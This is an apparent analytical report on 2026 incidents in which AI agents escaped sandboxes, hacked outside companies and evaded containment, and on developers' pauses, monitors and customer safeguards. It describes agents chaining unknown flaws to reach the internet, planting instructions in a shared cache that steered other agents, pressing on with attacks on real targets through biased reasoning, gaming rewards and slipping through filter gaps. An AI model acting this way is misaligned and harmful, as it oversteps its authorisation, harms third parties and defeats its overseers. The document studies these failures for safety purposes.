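Green writes that agents inside OpenAI's training and evaluation systems began looking for a way onto the internet around April, and that by late May they had found one by combining several previously unknown flaws. The attack on Hugging Face used two more. Routine patching would not have closed these flaws, because no patches existed.

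Green is just as clear about the neglect. Besides the ignored sighting of the message board in May, he points out that staff rebuilt the compromised service in July without patching an operating system flaw that had been public for weeks. A patch might not have stopped an agent that could find unknown flaws, but leaving a published flaw open after a known break-in is still hard to defend.

He also identifies a problem that neither explanation fully covers. Agents in separate sandboxes found that they could leave instructions for each other in a shared software cache, and those instructions changed what the recipients did. In a passage that Willison (2026) quotes, Green warns that this supplies both halves of a worm, a program that spreads itself between computers. One half is a message that takes over an agent, and the other is an agent that passes the message on. He expects that email, Slack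 or shared documents could carry such messages between personal agents.

Each sandbox could work as designed while this happened. The designers had separated the agents from one another's machines but given them a common place to write. Security engineers have long worried about shared resources, so a careful review might have caught the problem. But they usually worry that one program will steal or corrupt another's data, and here the danger was that one agent would persuade another.

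### The incidents sorted by cause

The table sorts nine cases by general cause, counting Anthropic's four separately. The last column is a judgement about practices that were well established before 2026.

| Case | General cause | Would known practice have stopped it? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | Previously unknown flaws, then inaction after warnings | Probably not the first exit, but probably the July attack |
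| Anthropic (four), OpenAI (one) and Meta (one), in outside evaluations | Misconfiguration that left the internet open | Yes |
| AISI's hacking exercise | Internet access deliberately granted | Perhaps, with enforced limits on targets and live monitoring |
| OpenAI's September training run | A gap in the network filter | Probably |

In the Hugging Face case, the two explanations apply to different dates. Agents first got out in May through previously unknown flaws, but they could still get out on July 8 because of decisions made in May, June and early July. A developer following ordinary incident procedure would have kept the evaluations stopped until someone understood the first escape. OpenAI might also have prevented that escape by copying the software its agents needed into the sandbox beforehand and removing the connection, though this would have been less convenient.

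The misconfigured evaluations are the clearest support for the neglect explanation. *Third-party cyber evaluations involving OpenAI models* (Willison, 2026) reports that OpenAI's case began when a mistake in Irregular's test environment gave a model access to the public internet. The name of the model's fictional target happened to match a real domain. OpenAI said the case involved neither a sandbox escape nor an unknown flaw. Anthropic believes its incidents would not have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. Someone could have found the error by trying to open an outside web page from inside the environment.

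The six-to-one count of neglect over capability is misleading, because the six misconfiguration cases may stem from a single mistake repeated for several customers. All six came from environments built by Irregular, and the company told Reuters that Meta's case involved the same problem Anthropic had reported, according to Tech Trenches' *How Four AI Labs Breached Nine Real Companies*. The cases also differ in scale, since many agents worked together in the attack on Hugging Face, whereas agents worked alone in each of Anthropic's incidents.

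Clearer instructions might not have prevented the failures in AISI's exercise. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that, in AISI's later analysis, Mythos 5 kept trying to attack even after repeatedly receiving information that its target was a real person with no part in the test. An enforced list of permitted sites would have been safer, but it would also have made the test less like a real attack.

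In September, after OpenAI had spent the summer repairing its defences, an agent got through a gap in the filter and reached an outside chatbot. Hindustan Times' *AI security needs to get much more robust* takes the capability view, arguing that nobody can truly control a system that finds loopholes on its own. But incomplete filtering is a long-known weakness. The case suggests that known engineering is harder to finish than the neglect explanation implies, even for a company with strong reasons to be careful.

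Google's three cases are difficult to classify. Google confirmed in September that its Gemini model had reached three companies in May, guessing passwords in one case and finding exposed credentials in the other two, but it had not published an account. According to Tech Trenches, Google said the model stopped each time.

### The model's own disposition

Both explanations concern the barrier. The number of escapes also depends on how often agents test it:

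escapes = runs × share of runs with an attempt × chance that an attempt succeeds

Suppose agents attempt to escape in 20 per cent of 10,000 runs and 1 per cent of attempts succeed, which gives 20 escapes. Training that cuts the share of runs with an attempt to 2 per cent reduces this to 2 escapes. A stronger barrier that lets only 0.1 per cent of attempts succeed would have the same effect without the training. But if someone leaves the internet open and every attempt succeeds, there are 200 escapes even with the training.

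Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) shows how much a model's willingness to attack can vary. The company built a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face attack and made its flaws easy to exploit, so that the result would depend more on willingness than on skill. None of Anthropic's eight production models, including Opus 4.8, attacked the simulated Hugging Face. A version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had trained to exploit flaws in how its tasks were scored attacked in 38 per cent of runs, so the difference came from training. The simulation is too simple to show how often a real attack would happen.

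The AISI case suggests the same conclusion. Kumari reports that when Anthropic replayed it from one point in the transcript, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83 per cent of runs, compared with 0 to 13 per cent for three other models.

In July, Anthropic described its first three incidents as closer to operational failures, which is roughly the neglect explanation. But by September it attributed the incidents to a configuration error and two faults in the models. One is biased reasoning, in which a model reads evidence in whatever way justifies carrying on. The other is recklessness, a willingness to continue a task even when this could cause harm.

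Anthropic tested for biased reasoning by showing fresh copies of Mythos 5 the results of its actions one at a time, without the rest of the transcript. The copies judged 79 per cent of the results to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly recognised such signs in the results of only about 1 per cent of its actions. The model could evidently read the results correctly, so greater capability alone would not have solved the problem.

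Anthropic also tested adding the scope statement missing from the original prompts. When researchers inserted a reminder of the permitted targets immediately before a harmful step, Mythos 5 stopped 90 per cent of the time. It stopped only 40 per cent of the time when three of its own turns came between the reminder and the step, and it never stopped without a reminder. Opus 4.7 was more responsive. A notice on the target system that access was not permitted cut how often it engaged from about 69 per cent to 23 per cent, and a stronger note from the operator cut this to zero. Defining the scope is worth doing, but an instruction at the start of a run lasting thousands of steps may have little effect by the end.

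The fourth incident shows how an engineering fault can keep a model running after it tries to stop. An early version of Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable, recognised that the task was now impossible and tried to abort, but a misconfiguration in Anthropic's software prevented it. The model tried to give up seven more times during the run, and between attempts it broke into a third party's system. A working exit command might have prevented the incident.

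### A warning that did not come

Anthropic's experience suggests that developers cannot measure disposition reliably enough to relax containment for well-behaved models and concentrate on the others. The company says its pre-release auditing "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". The auditors had never tried a hacking exercise that both mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution. They have since added such tests, but Anthropic expects other gaps remain.

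Anthropic also made a training choice it now regrets. It trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with a few early environments that rewarded the model for accepting failure when it met a legitimate obstacle. Anthropic released the version trained without them, which employees found much more usable. That version did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the normal variation between training runs. In a later experiment, a version trained with a broader set of these environments averaged 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, where lower is better, compared with 4.1 for the released model.

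This work was left undone, but it is unfair to call it known engineering, because Anthropic had little evidence at the time that the environments helped and some weak evidence that they made the model lazy. Competition for users also pushed against caution while the evidence for caution was still poor.

OpenAI reports better behaviour in its newer models too. In one internal test of computer use, the share of misaligned outcomes fell from 18.8 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol to 3.4 per cent with GPT-6 Astra, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*. But Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor when OpenAI tested its ability to evade oversight, so some of the gain may come with weaker detection. OpenAI also acknowledges that passing safety tests does not guarantee good conduct in unusual situations.

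### Undone work as a form of lag

People who think capability has outrun containment can reply that neglecting known safeguards also causes a lag. A customer whose data an agent steals is harmed just as much if the missing safeguard was an old one. Cutting a computer off from the internet was possible decades before AI agents existed, but this safeguard was still used late. Anthropic's earliest known incident was in January 2026, and the company described its new requirements for outside evaluators on August 31, at least seven months later.

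Cost and competition help explain such delays. Axios reports that soaring computing costs and the pace of development are squeezing the people who evaluate frontier models. Irregular argues that a test without internet access can't show what a model would do to real systems, so isolation also limits what evaluators can learn. Commercial pressure also affects how much access agents get. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* says that a year earlier the company would have rejected out of hand giving Claude enough access to take down an internal service. That access is now routine, and Anthropic argues that not deploying agents means giving up more as they become able to do more work.

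The reply is right about the harm, but it can make the idea of a lag too broad to be useful. If every careless mistake counts, a developer could have a lag even if capability stood still. A better test is whether the same mistake would have mattered with weaker agents. In 2024, an open connection would probably have caused little more than embarrassment, because that year's models were much less able to break into a company. By 2026, the same error let an agent steal production data. Growing capability made carelessness more harmful, and developers were slow to take the extra care this required.

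On this evidence, neglect explains more of the 2026 incidents than unknown flaws do. The capability explanation is more plausible for future incidents, because developers could fix a bad configuration and still face a more capable agent six months later.

### What would separate the explanations

The most useful evidence would be the record of sandboxes that independent auditors had examined before agents used them. If agents kept escaping sandboxes that had passed, through previously unknown flaws, that would strongly support the capability explanation. Neglect would be the better explanation if the remaining failures came almost entirely from unaudited environments or old mistakes. Incident reports would need to state whether each flaw was already public, whether a fix existed and whether anyone had seen a warning.

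Researchers would also have to separate a model's ability to escape from its willingness to try. They could put several generations of models in the same audited sandbox and tell each one to escape, which would largely remove differences in willingness. A rising success rate would then show that growing capability was making the barrier less effective. To measure how often the models try to escape without being told to, researchers could run them on ordinary work.

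Outside audits have begun, but they don't yet supply this record. METR and Redwood Research found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal monitoring during a pilot review between July 21 and August 11, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. One of them could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions. OpenAI says it has fixed the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators have not verified this. They gave OpenAI a 61-page report and published only a broad summary. Outsiders could learn much more about the cause from a public list that marked each weakness as a familiar error or a new kind of problem.

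A fall in the number of incidents would be hard to attribute to stronger containment. Ryan reports in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* that Anthropic says it has hardened its evaluation environments, but that it has also temporarily stopped many of the evaluations that gave models internet access. The pause leaves fewer agents in a position to cause an incident, so the total could fall even if the barriers were no stronger.

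## How quickly do developers catch up, and do they hold models back until they have?

OpenAI restarted its largest training run on August 28, 39 days after it began containing the agents that had attacked Hugging Face. Twenty-three days later, one of its research models got onto the internet from a training environment that should have been closed.

Pauses give outsiders one of their few chances to measure how long a repair takes. Each has a start, a condition for restarting and usually an end, and anyone can look afterwards at whether the same kind of failure came back. The measure is rough, because a company that sets itself an easy condition will seem to have made the repair quickly. The table lists the main pauses of 2026.

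| What stopped | Condition for restarting | How long | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: staff use of the model that published its contest result on GitHub | A monitor that reviews whole sequences of actions | Unknown | Limited access restored |
| OpenAI: reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release | Hardened environments and wider monitoring | Two weeks | Smaller-scale work continued |
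| OpenAI: its largest reinforcement learning run | New safety and security requirements | Until August 28 | New failure on September 20 |
| OpenAI: training and internal use of its most capable models | No internet access, and repair of flaws found in testing | 11 days, to October 1 | Too early to judge |
| Anthropic: changes to training environments | Repair and a new review | About a month, from April | Some faulty environments still got through |
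| Anthropic: outside cyber evaluations | New rules for evaluators | At most 39 days, from July 23 | Some tests with internet access suspended as of November |
| Anthropic: higher-risk training environments | A classifier that blocks escape attempts | Several weeks | Some still paused on August 31 |
| Anthropic: initial training of its next model | Better security and alignment | At least six weeks, from November | Due to start in January 2027 |

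### OpenAI's summer repair

Right after the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI stopped running its frontier models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that reach the internet. It then reviewed the workloads one at a time and resumed some under tighter controls, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Many of the workloads involving Astra, then unreleased, were still paused on August 18.

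*OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the pause was the first time OpenAI had stopped any AI development over safety, and that work on customer products continued throughout. OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were not a direct reaction to Hugging Face. Astra's growing skill at hacking was the other reason for the pause, so its length doesn't measure only how long it took to fix one failure.

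OpenAI redesigned its network controls so that an agent breaking into one workload or supporting service would not gain internet access as a result. It also widened its monitoring. Detectors now inspect the model's internal activity at every token and pass suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system detecting a concern. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm.

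Under Schwartau's rule, the barrier has to hold for longer than detection and response take together. That should now be about an hour, plus however long the system takes to flag anything, down from about 12 days in July. OpenAI's contest-winning model spent about an hour getting around its restrictions, so the barrier still has to hold for a while even if the monitoring works as planned. The new default may be the more valuable change, because doubt is now a reason to stop, which it was not in June.

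OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing cost of running the models it watches. A company under pressure to save money would therefore have a reason to reduce coverage.

### The failure of September 20

TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) dates the escape through the network filter to September 20. ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* says the pause ended on October 1, so it began around September 20. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* dates the escape to September 2, which would mean that OpenAI waited more than two weeks before stopping, but that date is probably an error.

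Detection had improved since July. This time a monitor caught the model, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*, but TechSpot reports that a kill switch failed. OpenAI announced the wider pause on September 25, hours after disclosing that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on US government websites during the summer. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, quotes the company's promise to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". OpenAI also expected to have to pause again.

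The August repair had partly worked, but it failed to secure the network, which was one of its aims. OpenAI used the September pause to test its defences much harder, by setting teams of agents to break out of its research environments. The agents exploited previously unknown flaws and badly configured services to escape sandboxes, move between systems and reach the live internet. Some of these weaknesses were presumably already there when OpenAI restarted its largest run in August, and a similar test before August 28 might have found them.

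OpenAI fixed what the agents had found, barred frontier training from the internet and resumed on October 1. It told the public three weeks later. According to ANI, OpenAI said it had found no route to the internet that agents "could trivially exploit" while hiding their activity from its monitors. That does not rule out routes that are difficult to exploit, which a more capable model may find easier.

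One of the flaws was in Brotli, a widely used program for compressing data. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that Brotli's developers corrected the flaw in their source code in February, before anyone knew it was dangerous, but did not release a new version at the time. People who used the released versions remained unprotected for more than half a year after the correction.

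By November OpenAI also had a new way of stopping its models, called Control Room. The software that runs a model must get permission from Control Room before producing any output, and permission is refused if someone has stopped the job. The Insider reports that output stops within 35 seconds of the decision to stop it. That figure excludes the time a person takes to receive the alert and judge it, but the monitor can also order a stop directly, without waiting for a person. If Control Room breaks down, every request is blocked until it recovers, a rule that at first applied only to frontier research.

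### Anthropic's pauses

Anthropic's quickest repair set training back only three days because staff noticed the problem early. In February, they saw that Mythos Preview was addressing notes to a "reviewer" nobody had mentioned and adding excessive disclaimers to earn a reward meant for honesty. Anthropic went back to a version saved before the model had learned these habits, changed the training environments and resumed training.

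The April freeze required more work. Anthropic rebuilt its review process, and every repaired environment had to pass a new review before it could be used in another training run. Faulty environments still got through, in some cases because human reviewers dismissed correct warnings as false alarms.

Reports differ on when Anthropic reassigned its 150 or so product engineers. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* describes the move as if it were under way at the end of August, but Anthropic's post and Gizmodo's *Anthropic Says It Hit the Brakes on AI Testing Following Autonomous Hacks* (2026) say it began in early April, before the July disclosures. Product teams stopped developing most new features, and each had to meet strict criteria before returning to its old work. Most teams had met them by early summer, after roughly two to three months.

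This was about as well organised as a voluntary repair can be, with a clear aim and a defined end. It still missed evaluations, so we can learn little from a repair time about the parts of a system that nobody thought to repair.

In mid-August, Anthropic said its guardrails prevented the misbehaviour that might call for a pause like OpenAI's, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Twelve days after that report, Anthropic disclosed that it had paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. The statement and the pause may be consistent, since Anthropic was responding to incidents in evaluations, but the statement would have given readers in August the wrong impression.

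No incident prompted the latest delay, unlike the earlier ones. On November 30, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the first and most expensive stage, in which a model learns from a large body of data. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces his explanation that Anthropic wanted a higher standard of alignment and security than it had at the time. The main security concern is theft of the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Smaller research runs continue and will make up some of the lost time, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026).

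Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date or will see the new one, and that Anthropic alone decides when the work is good enough. The objection is fair, but Anthropic had mentioned the delay in the prospectus for its stock market listing, filed on October 26. A false statement there carries legal risk, so the same critic accepts that something was probably moved. Meanwhile, Anthropic kept releasing products, with Claude Opus 5.5 in September and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 in November.

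### Releasing Astra with its strongest functions held back

A developer can withhold part of a model instead of the whole model. OpenAI did this with GPT-6 Astra, the first model it rated Critical for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for dangerous capabilities. A model is rated Critical if, without human help, it can either find unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and build working attacks on them, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a protected target given only a general goal.

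On August 7, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level, and it paused internal work on the model that did not meet stricter security requirements. It confirmed the rating on September 1 and began the release on September 3, 27 days after the first warning.

When the general version came out, only a small group of testers got the advanced cyber functions, with access for more defenders to follow. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the model refused 91.5 per cent of requests in a set of attempts to get around its restrictions on cyber help, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The share that got past the model's own refusals therefore fell from 41 to 8.5 per cent, which is still too high for refusals to be the only safeguard. If each attempt had an independent 8.5 per cent chance of success, someone who tried ten times would have a 59 per cent chance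 of getting through at least once. OpenAI adds classifiers and account checks for this reason.

OpenAI also gave its models very hard or impossible hacking tasks in which they could attack the surrounding infrastructure instead of solving the task. GPT-5.6 Sol attempted such an attack in 56 per cent of tests and Astra in none. The improvement is large, but OpenAI doesn't say how many tests it ran, so readers can't calculate an upper limit on how often Astra would attempt one.

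In production, a monitor watches for unauthorised actions and can stop a task. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) notes that the monitor sometimes stops legitimate work, including long tasks unrelated to security. OpenAI accepted more disruption at launch than it wants in the long run, and said it would adjust the safeguards to reduce it. Each adjustment could also weaken the original level of protection.

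The public got the capability and its safeguards at the same time, so by OpenAI's own tests there was no lag between their release dates. But Astra existed inside the company before the stricter rules did.

OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, the successor to GPT-6 Astra, in late September because it fell short at "staying within scope and authorization" and at telling users what it had done, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). It released GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17. According to Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), the new model's system card, the safety report published with it, describes its alignment as similar to GPT-6 Astra's with some regressions. OpenAI therefore seems to have required the new model to behave about as well as the one already on sale. That standard stops products from getting much worse, but a more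 capable model with unchanged behaviour can do more damage when it misbehaves.

When a developer holds back a release, the model is still in use inside the company. Employees of OpenAI and Anthropic told Axios in November that unreleased models had become harder to control and that some might never reach the public, according to Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026). Anthropic replied that keeping a system in-house does not remove its risks.

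### Promises made in advance

Developers paused more often in 2026, but in February of that year Anthropic dropped the unconditional pledge to pause from its Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for matching safeguards to capabilities. It published a roadmap of planned safeguards instead. Unlike a pledge to pause, a roadmap doesn't hold new models back, so they can keep arriving before the planned dates.

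The roadmap sets a target of January 2027 for automated detection of cyber misuse, about 11 months after the policy changed. If the length of task that agents can complete doubles every four months, it grows nearly sevenfold in that time. If new models keep taking the lead on METR's tracker at the rate they did up to May 2026, six or seven would do so over the same period. Anthropic's released models already run with cyber classifiers, so customers have some protection before January. But a detection system designed for the models of February 2026 would be well out of date by its deadline.

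OpenAI slowed development of its Astra model because its Preparedness Framework, a commitment it had made in advance, required it to do so until the right safeguards were in place, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). But the company itself judged whether Astra had crossed the threshold and whether the safeguards were good enough.

In September, OpenAI proposed going further and requiring a safety case before any more frontier training. A safety case is a written argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting. The Insider reports that by November, every research job in which a model acted as an agent needed an approved safety case. Researchers therefore have to show that a run is safe before it starts, instead of waiting for someone to find a reason to stop it.

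The value of a safety case depends largely on who approves it and how hard they try to refute it. OpenAI believed on August 28 that its new requirements were in place, and a safety case written that day could easily have listed the network filter as evidence. The attacks by its own agents in September were a better check than that document would have been.

### The dispute over pacing

Amodei wants to slow AI development enough to build powerful AI safely. He calls a halt infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might build it first and because he thinks it can be built safely. He proposes a law that would block the training or deployment of models that cross certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. He also wants compulsory outside testing. Tech Trenches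 adds that he would have every frontier developer wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to build the next. Anthropic has imposed a 14-day wait on itself, with exemptions for safety work.

On November 22, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers agree on a common ceiling for capability and stay below it until they can monitor their models better. One of his measures of capability, according to Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026), is how well a model predicts the next token in a fixed set of text. OpenAI's version of this score, where lower is better, fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4. Pachocki thinks new capabilities may appear at around 0.68 to 0.70, though he does not know what they would be.

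A ceiling needs a measure that developers can't evade, and this one has two gaps. Developers use different data, so their scores aren't comparable, and training after pretraining can make a model more capable without changing its score. The second gap is serious because OpenAI traced its agents' behaviour in the 2026 failures partly to reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. Pachocki himself recommends combining several measures.

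President Trump told reporters in September that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", because it leads China by a lot and he intends to keep that lead. According to Condon, Trump considers fears about AI overblown. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, has also argued against an industry-wide slowdown.

Other critics think the developers are doing far too little. Gizmodo accuses them of professing restraint while they continue to train and release models. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, considers even Anthropic's best practices "woefully inadequate" and doubts that setting a good example is worth much if it also speeds up the race. Neither argument shows that the pauses were useless. During its 11-day pause in September, OpenAI found ways out of its sandboxes that it had not found while training continued.

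The disagreement with Trump is largely about how much time the leading developers can safely lose. Amodei says that American developers are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. On those figures, a six-week delay uses up between an eighth and a quarter of the lead over China, and nearly half of a three-month lead over an American rival. A law binding every American developer would largely prevent the loss of ground to American rivals, which is what discourages a company from pausing alone. It would not prevent the loss to China, and a few such delays a year could use up most of a six-month lead unless Chinese developers slowed down as well.

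## Do the organisations that use agents have safeguards to match?

A company that buys an agent takes on part of the work of containing it. The developer trains the model and may supply a sandbox or a monitor. The customer decides which files, accounts and systems the agent can reach, and who stops it when something goes wrong.

### How far agents have spread

*The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports on a survey that the consulting firm McKinsey ran in May and June. Among respondents at organisations with annual revenue above $1 billion, 40 per cent said they were scaling AI agents, up from 27 per cent a year earlier. At smaller organisations the share stayed at 22 per cent.

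In the previous edition, McKinsey (2025) explained "scaling" as expanding deployment and adoption of the technology within at least one business function. A company could qualify if its IT department had moved beyond a trial, even if no other department used agents. In 2026, respondents reported scaling agents most often in IT, where only about 12 per cent did so.

The survey counts respondents rather than firms. Benaich (2026) notes in *AI adoption in 2026* that the survey's 1,719 respondents come from 97 countries and that McKinsey weights their answers by each country's contribution to world GDP. The figure for large organisations is based on 595 people, which gives a sampling error of about plus or minus 4 percentage points before any weighting, so the 13-point rise is probably real. McKinsey sells advice on adopting AI and so has some interest in showing rapid growth, but it also reports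 that the share of respondents who see any effect on operating profit is unchanged at 37 per cent.

The survey has less information on safeguards. The 6 per cent of respondents whose organisations gain most from AI are much more likely than the rest to say they are working to prevent unauthorised or unintended actions, but their answers don't show whether the safeguards work.

### What a customer can find out

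*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) records what developers disclose about 30 prominent agents, chosen from 95 candidates. Each agent had to be able to work with little supervision, pursue complex goals, change things in its environment and handle loosely specified tasks. It also had to be publicly available, general in purpose and usable without programming skill, and either the product or its developer had to be prominent. The researchers filled in 45 fields for each agent, including its legal owner and any emergency stop.

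| What they found | Agents out of 30 |
|---|---|
| No published results from the developer's own safety tests | 25 |
| No information on testing by third parties | 23 |
| A documented sandbox or virtual machine | 9 |
| No usage monitoring, or only a notice at the usage limit | 12 |
| A documented way to pause or stop the agent | 20 |

Staufer and colleagues read public documents and did not test the products, so some of these agents may have a sandbox that the documents don't mention. Developers had four weeks to correct the entries, and only four offered substantive comments. The index also stops at the end of 2025, before the incidents of summer 2026. But customers choosing between products have much the same documents, so they can't tell whether an agent has a sandbox if the documents don't mention one.

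Business customers get the least information. For the 13 platforms that companies use to build agents to run their own workflows, the researchers found no information for 66 per cent of the fields on safety, evaluation and social impact, compared with 44 per cent for chat products. Seven of the 13 describe options for setting up guardrails but no sandboxing or containment, which leaves customers to contain the agents themselves.

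Only four of the 30 agents had a safety report about the agent itself rather than the model inside it. This is a serious omission because instructions and tools can greatly change a model's behaviour, as OpenAI's experiments with ChatGPT's production setup suggested. A customer who reads only the model's report has little idea how the product will behave.

Responsibility for an agent can be divided between vendor and customer, as it is with HubSpot's Breeze, a tool for building business agents. By default a person must approve the agent's actions, but a customer can have agents start automatically and run in the background without approval. Customers can't inspect the model, and they may use it in ways HubSpot didn't foresee. On some business platforms, the only way to stop one agent is to stop them all or withdraw the whole deployment, so an employee who is suspicious of one agent may well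 hesitate to stop it.

Part of the trouble is that managing agents is a new practice. After a meeting in Singapore in May 2026, more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, among them AI developers, government safety institutes and academics, set out ten principles for it. These include least privilege (giving an agent only the access its task requires), auditability and the ability to interrupt an agent. The contributors judged that some principles already have tools that work across products, while handling several agents at once, or parts from several suppliers, is still a research problem. They also thought that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and that better methods will not help much unless companies have stronger reasons to use them. The misconfigured evaluations of 2026 fit that judgement well.

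### Permissions and the means to stop

Some figures on what customers do in practice come from organisations with an interest in the results. *The Security Cost of Intelligence* (Choi, 2026) cites a 2026 survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body that promotes security practices. In that survey, 74 per cent of organisations gave agents more privileges than necessary, 79 per cent reported that agents create access routes that are hard to monitor, and only 22 per cent applied access controls consistently. These figures are rough indications at best.

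Choi also cites IBM, which sells security products, for the finding that 97 per cent of organisations that reported a security incident involving AI lacked proper access controls for their AI systems. The figure has no comparison group. If nearly all organisations without an incident lacked the same controls, it would show how common the weakness is, but not whether it caused the incidents.

Ziv Karliner, the chief executive of Pillar Security, proposes a stricter rule in SC Media. Before a company gives an agent more autonomy, it should have evidence that the agent keeps to its permissions under realistic attack, that something detects and stops violations, and that staff can shut the agent down and revoke its credentials. In his example, an agent that reconciles invoices may read the records and suggest corrections, but paying a supplier or changing a supplier's bank details should need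 separate authorisation that the agent cannot give itself.

Pillar sells security for AI systems, so Karliner gains if companies follow his advice. The rule is still a good one, since a company can take an afternoon to run its shutdown procedure and see whether it works. He adds that teams should repeat the tests whenever the model, tools or permissions change materially. That is harder for customers of a platform that picks the model automatically, as Breeze does, because they may not notice when the model changes.

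### Human review has a limited capacity

Many organisations count on a person to check an agent's work. In software, that check usually happens at the pull request, a proposed code change that colleagues can inspect before it is merged. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) measured what happened to this check at a mid-sized business software company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a target of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer.

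The study by He and colleagues covers 802 developers at the company. Among the 564 who were active in at least three months, authored pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, a 2.09-fold increase. Part of this rise was a company-wide trend, and the study's main estimate of the gain from using AI is 1.46-fold. Reviewers had to handle the whole increase, whatever its cause. Total pull requests grew by a factor of 3.1 and the number of reviewers by only 1.5, so the load per reviewer doubled.

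The share of pull requests that a human reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, while the share with an automated AI review rose from about 19 to 84 per cent. The share on which a person wrote at least one review comment fell from 39 to 21 per cent. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, but approved roughly twice as many as before without comment.

The percentages understate the growth in pull requests without human review because the total was also growing. If the 89 and 68 per cent figures cover the same periods as the volume figures, then for every 100 pull requests at the start, 11 had no human review. By the end, those 100 had grown to 310, of which about 99 had no human review, a ninefold increase.

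The share of changes that the company reverted (undid) stayed flat or fell slightly. In the two weeks after an AI-written change went in, its author was no more likely to open a bug fix in the same part of the codebase than to open a new feature there. If weaker review had let many more faults through, there should have been more reverts and repairs. This is decent evidence against a sudden fall in quality, and the automated reviewers may have deserved some of the trust the company placed in them.

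Reverts per developer rose more slowly than pull requests, but this falls well short of showing that human review was unnecessary. He and colleagues warn that reverts miss many defects, incidents and maintenance problems. They are an especially poor signal for containment, because a change that gives an agent more access than it needs can work perfectly well, so nobody would have a reason to undo it.

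The company also had unlimited AI budgets and many new codebases, so it may not be typical. Open-source projects offer a wider but messier view. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations with public AI code. People reviewed about 80 per cent of pull requests that showed no sign of AI, and the rate for AI-written ones was typically about 8 percentage points lower. The gap disappears when the analysis weights by contributor, which suggests that a few prolific accounts cause it. Among contributors the paper classes as "fleet operators", whose work shows stronger signs of automation, the review rate fell from about 50 per cent in early 2024 to below 30 per cent.

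*On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most open-source pull requests written by a person with AI were closed without explicit review. Those from people with little ownership of the code were approved faster and with less scrutiny than work by core members. The pattern was the reverse for purely human work. Reviewing AI-written code may also take longer. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which AI-generated code went through 11.8 per cent more rounds than human code, although He et al. found no such difference at their company.

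A firm that cites human review as its safeguard should therefore state how much of its agents' work people review, as it would for a monitor, and count silent approvals separately. These figures also cover only code that waits for approval, not agents that act directly on live systems.

### Why a better agent can be worth using less

Choi offers an economic reason for firms to hold back. In his model, a firm chooses how widely to deploy AI (α) and how much to spend on security (d), and its profit is:

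π = (θ + μ)α − α²/2 − [α/(α + d)] × λαθ − d

θ is the AI's capability, μ is how ready the organisation is to use it, and λ is how much damage a breach does. The first term is the value of deployment, and the second is the cost of reorganising work around it, which rises faster as deployment widens. The third is the expected loss from breaches. Wider deployment makes a breach more likely and more damaging, while security spending makes it less likely.

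The result depends on the θ in the loss term, which makes a breach more damaging the more capable the system is. Choi assumes that firms give more capable AI more access and authority to get value from it, and that their controls have not caught up.

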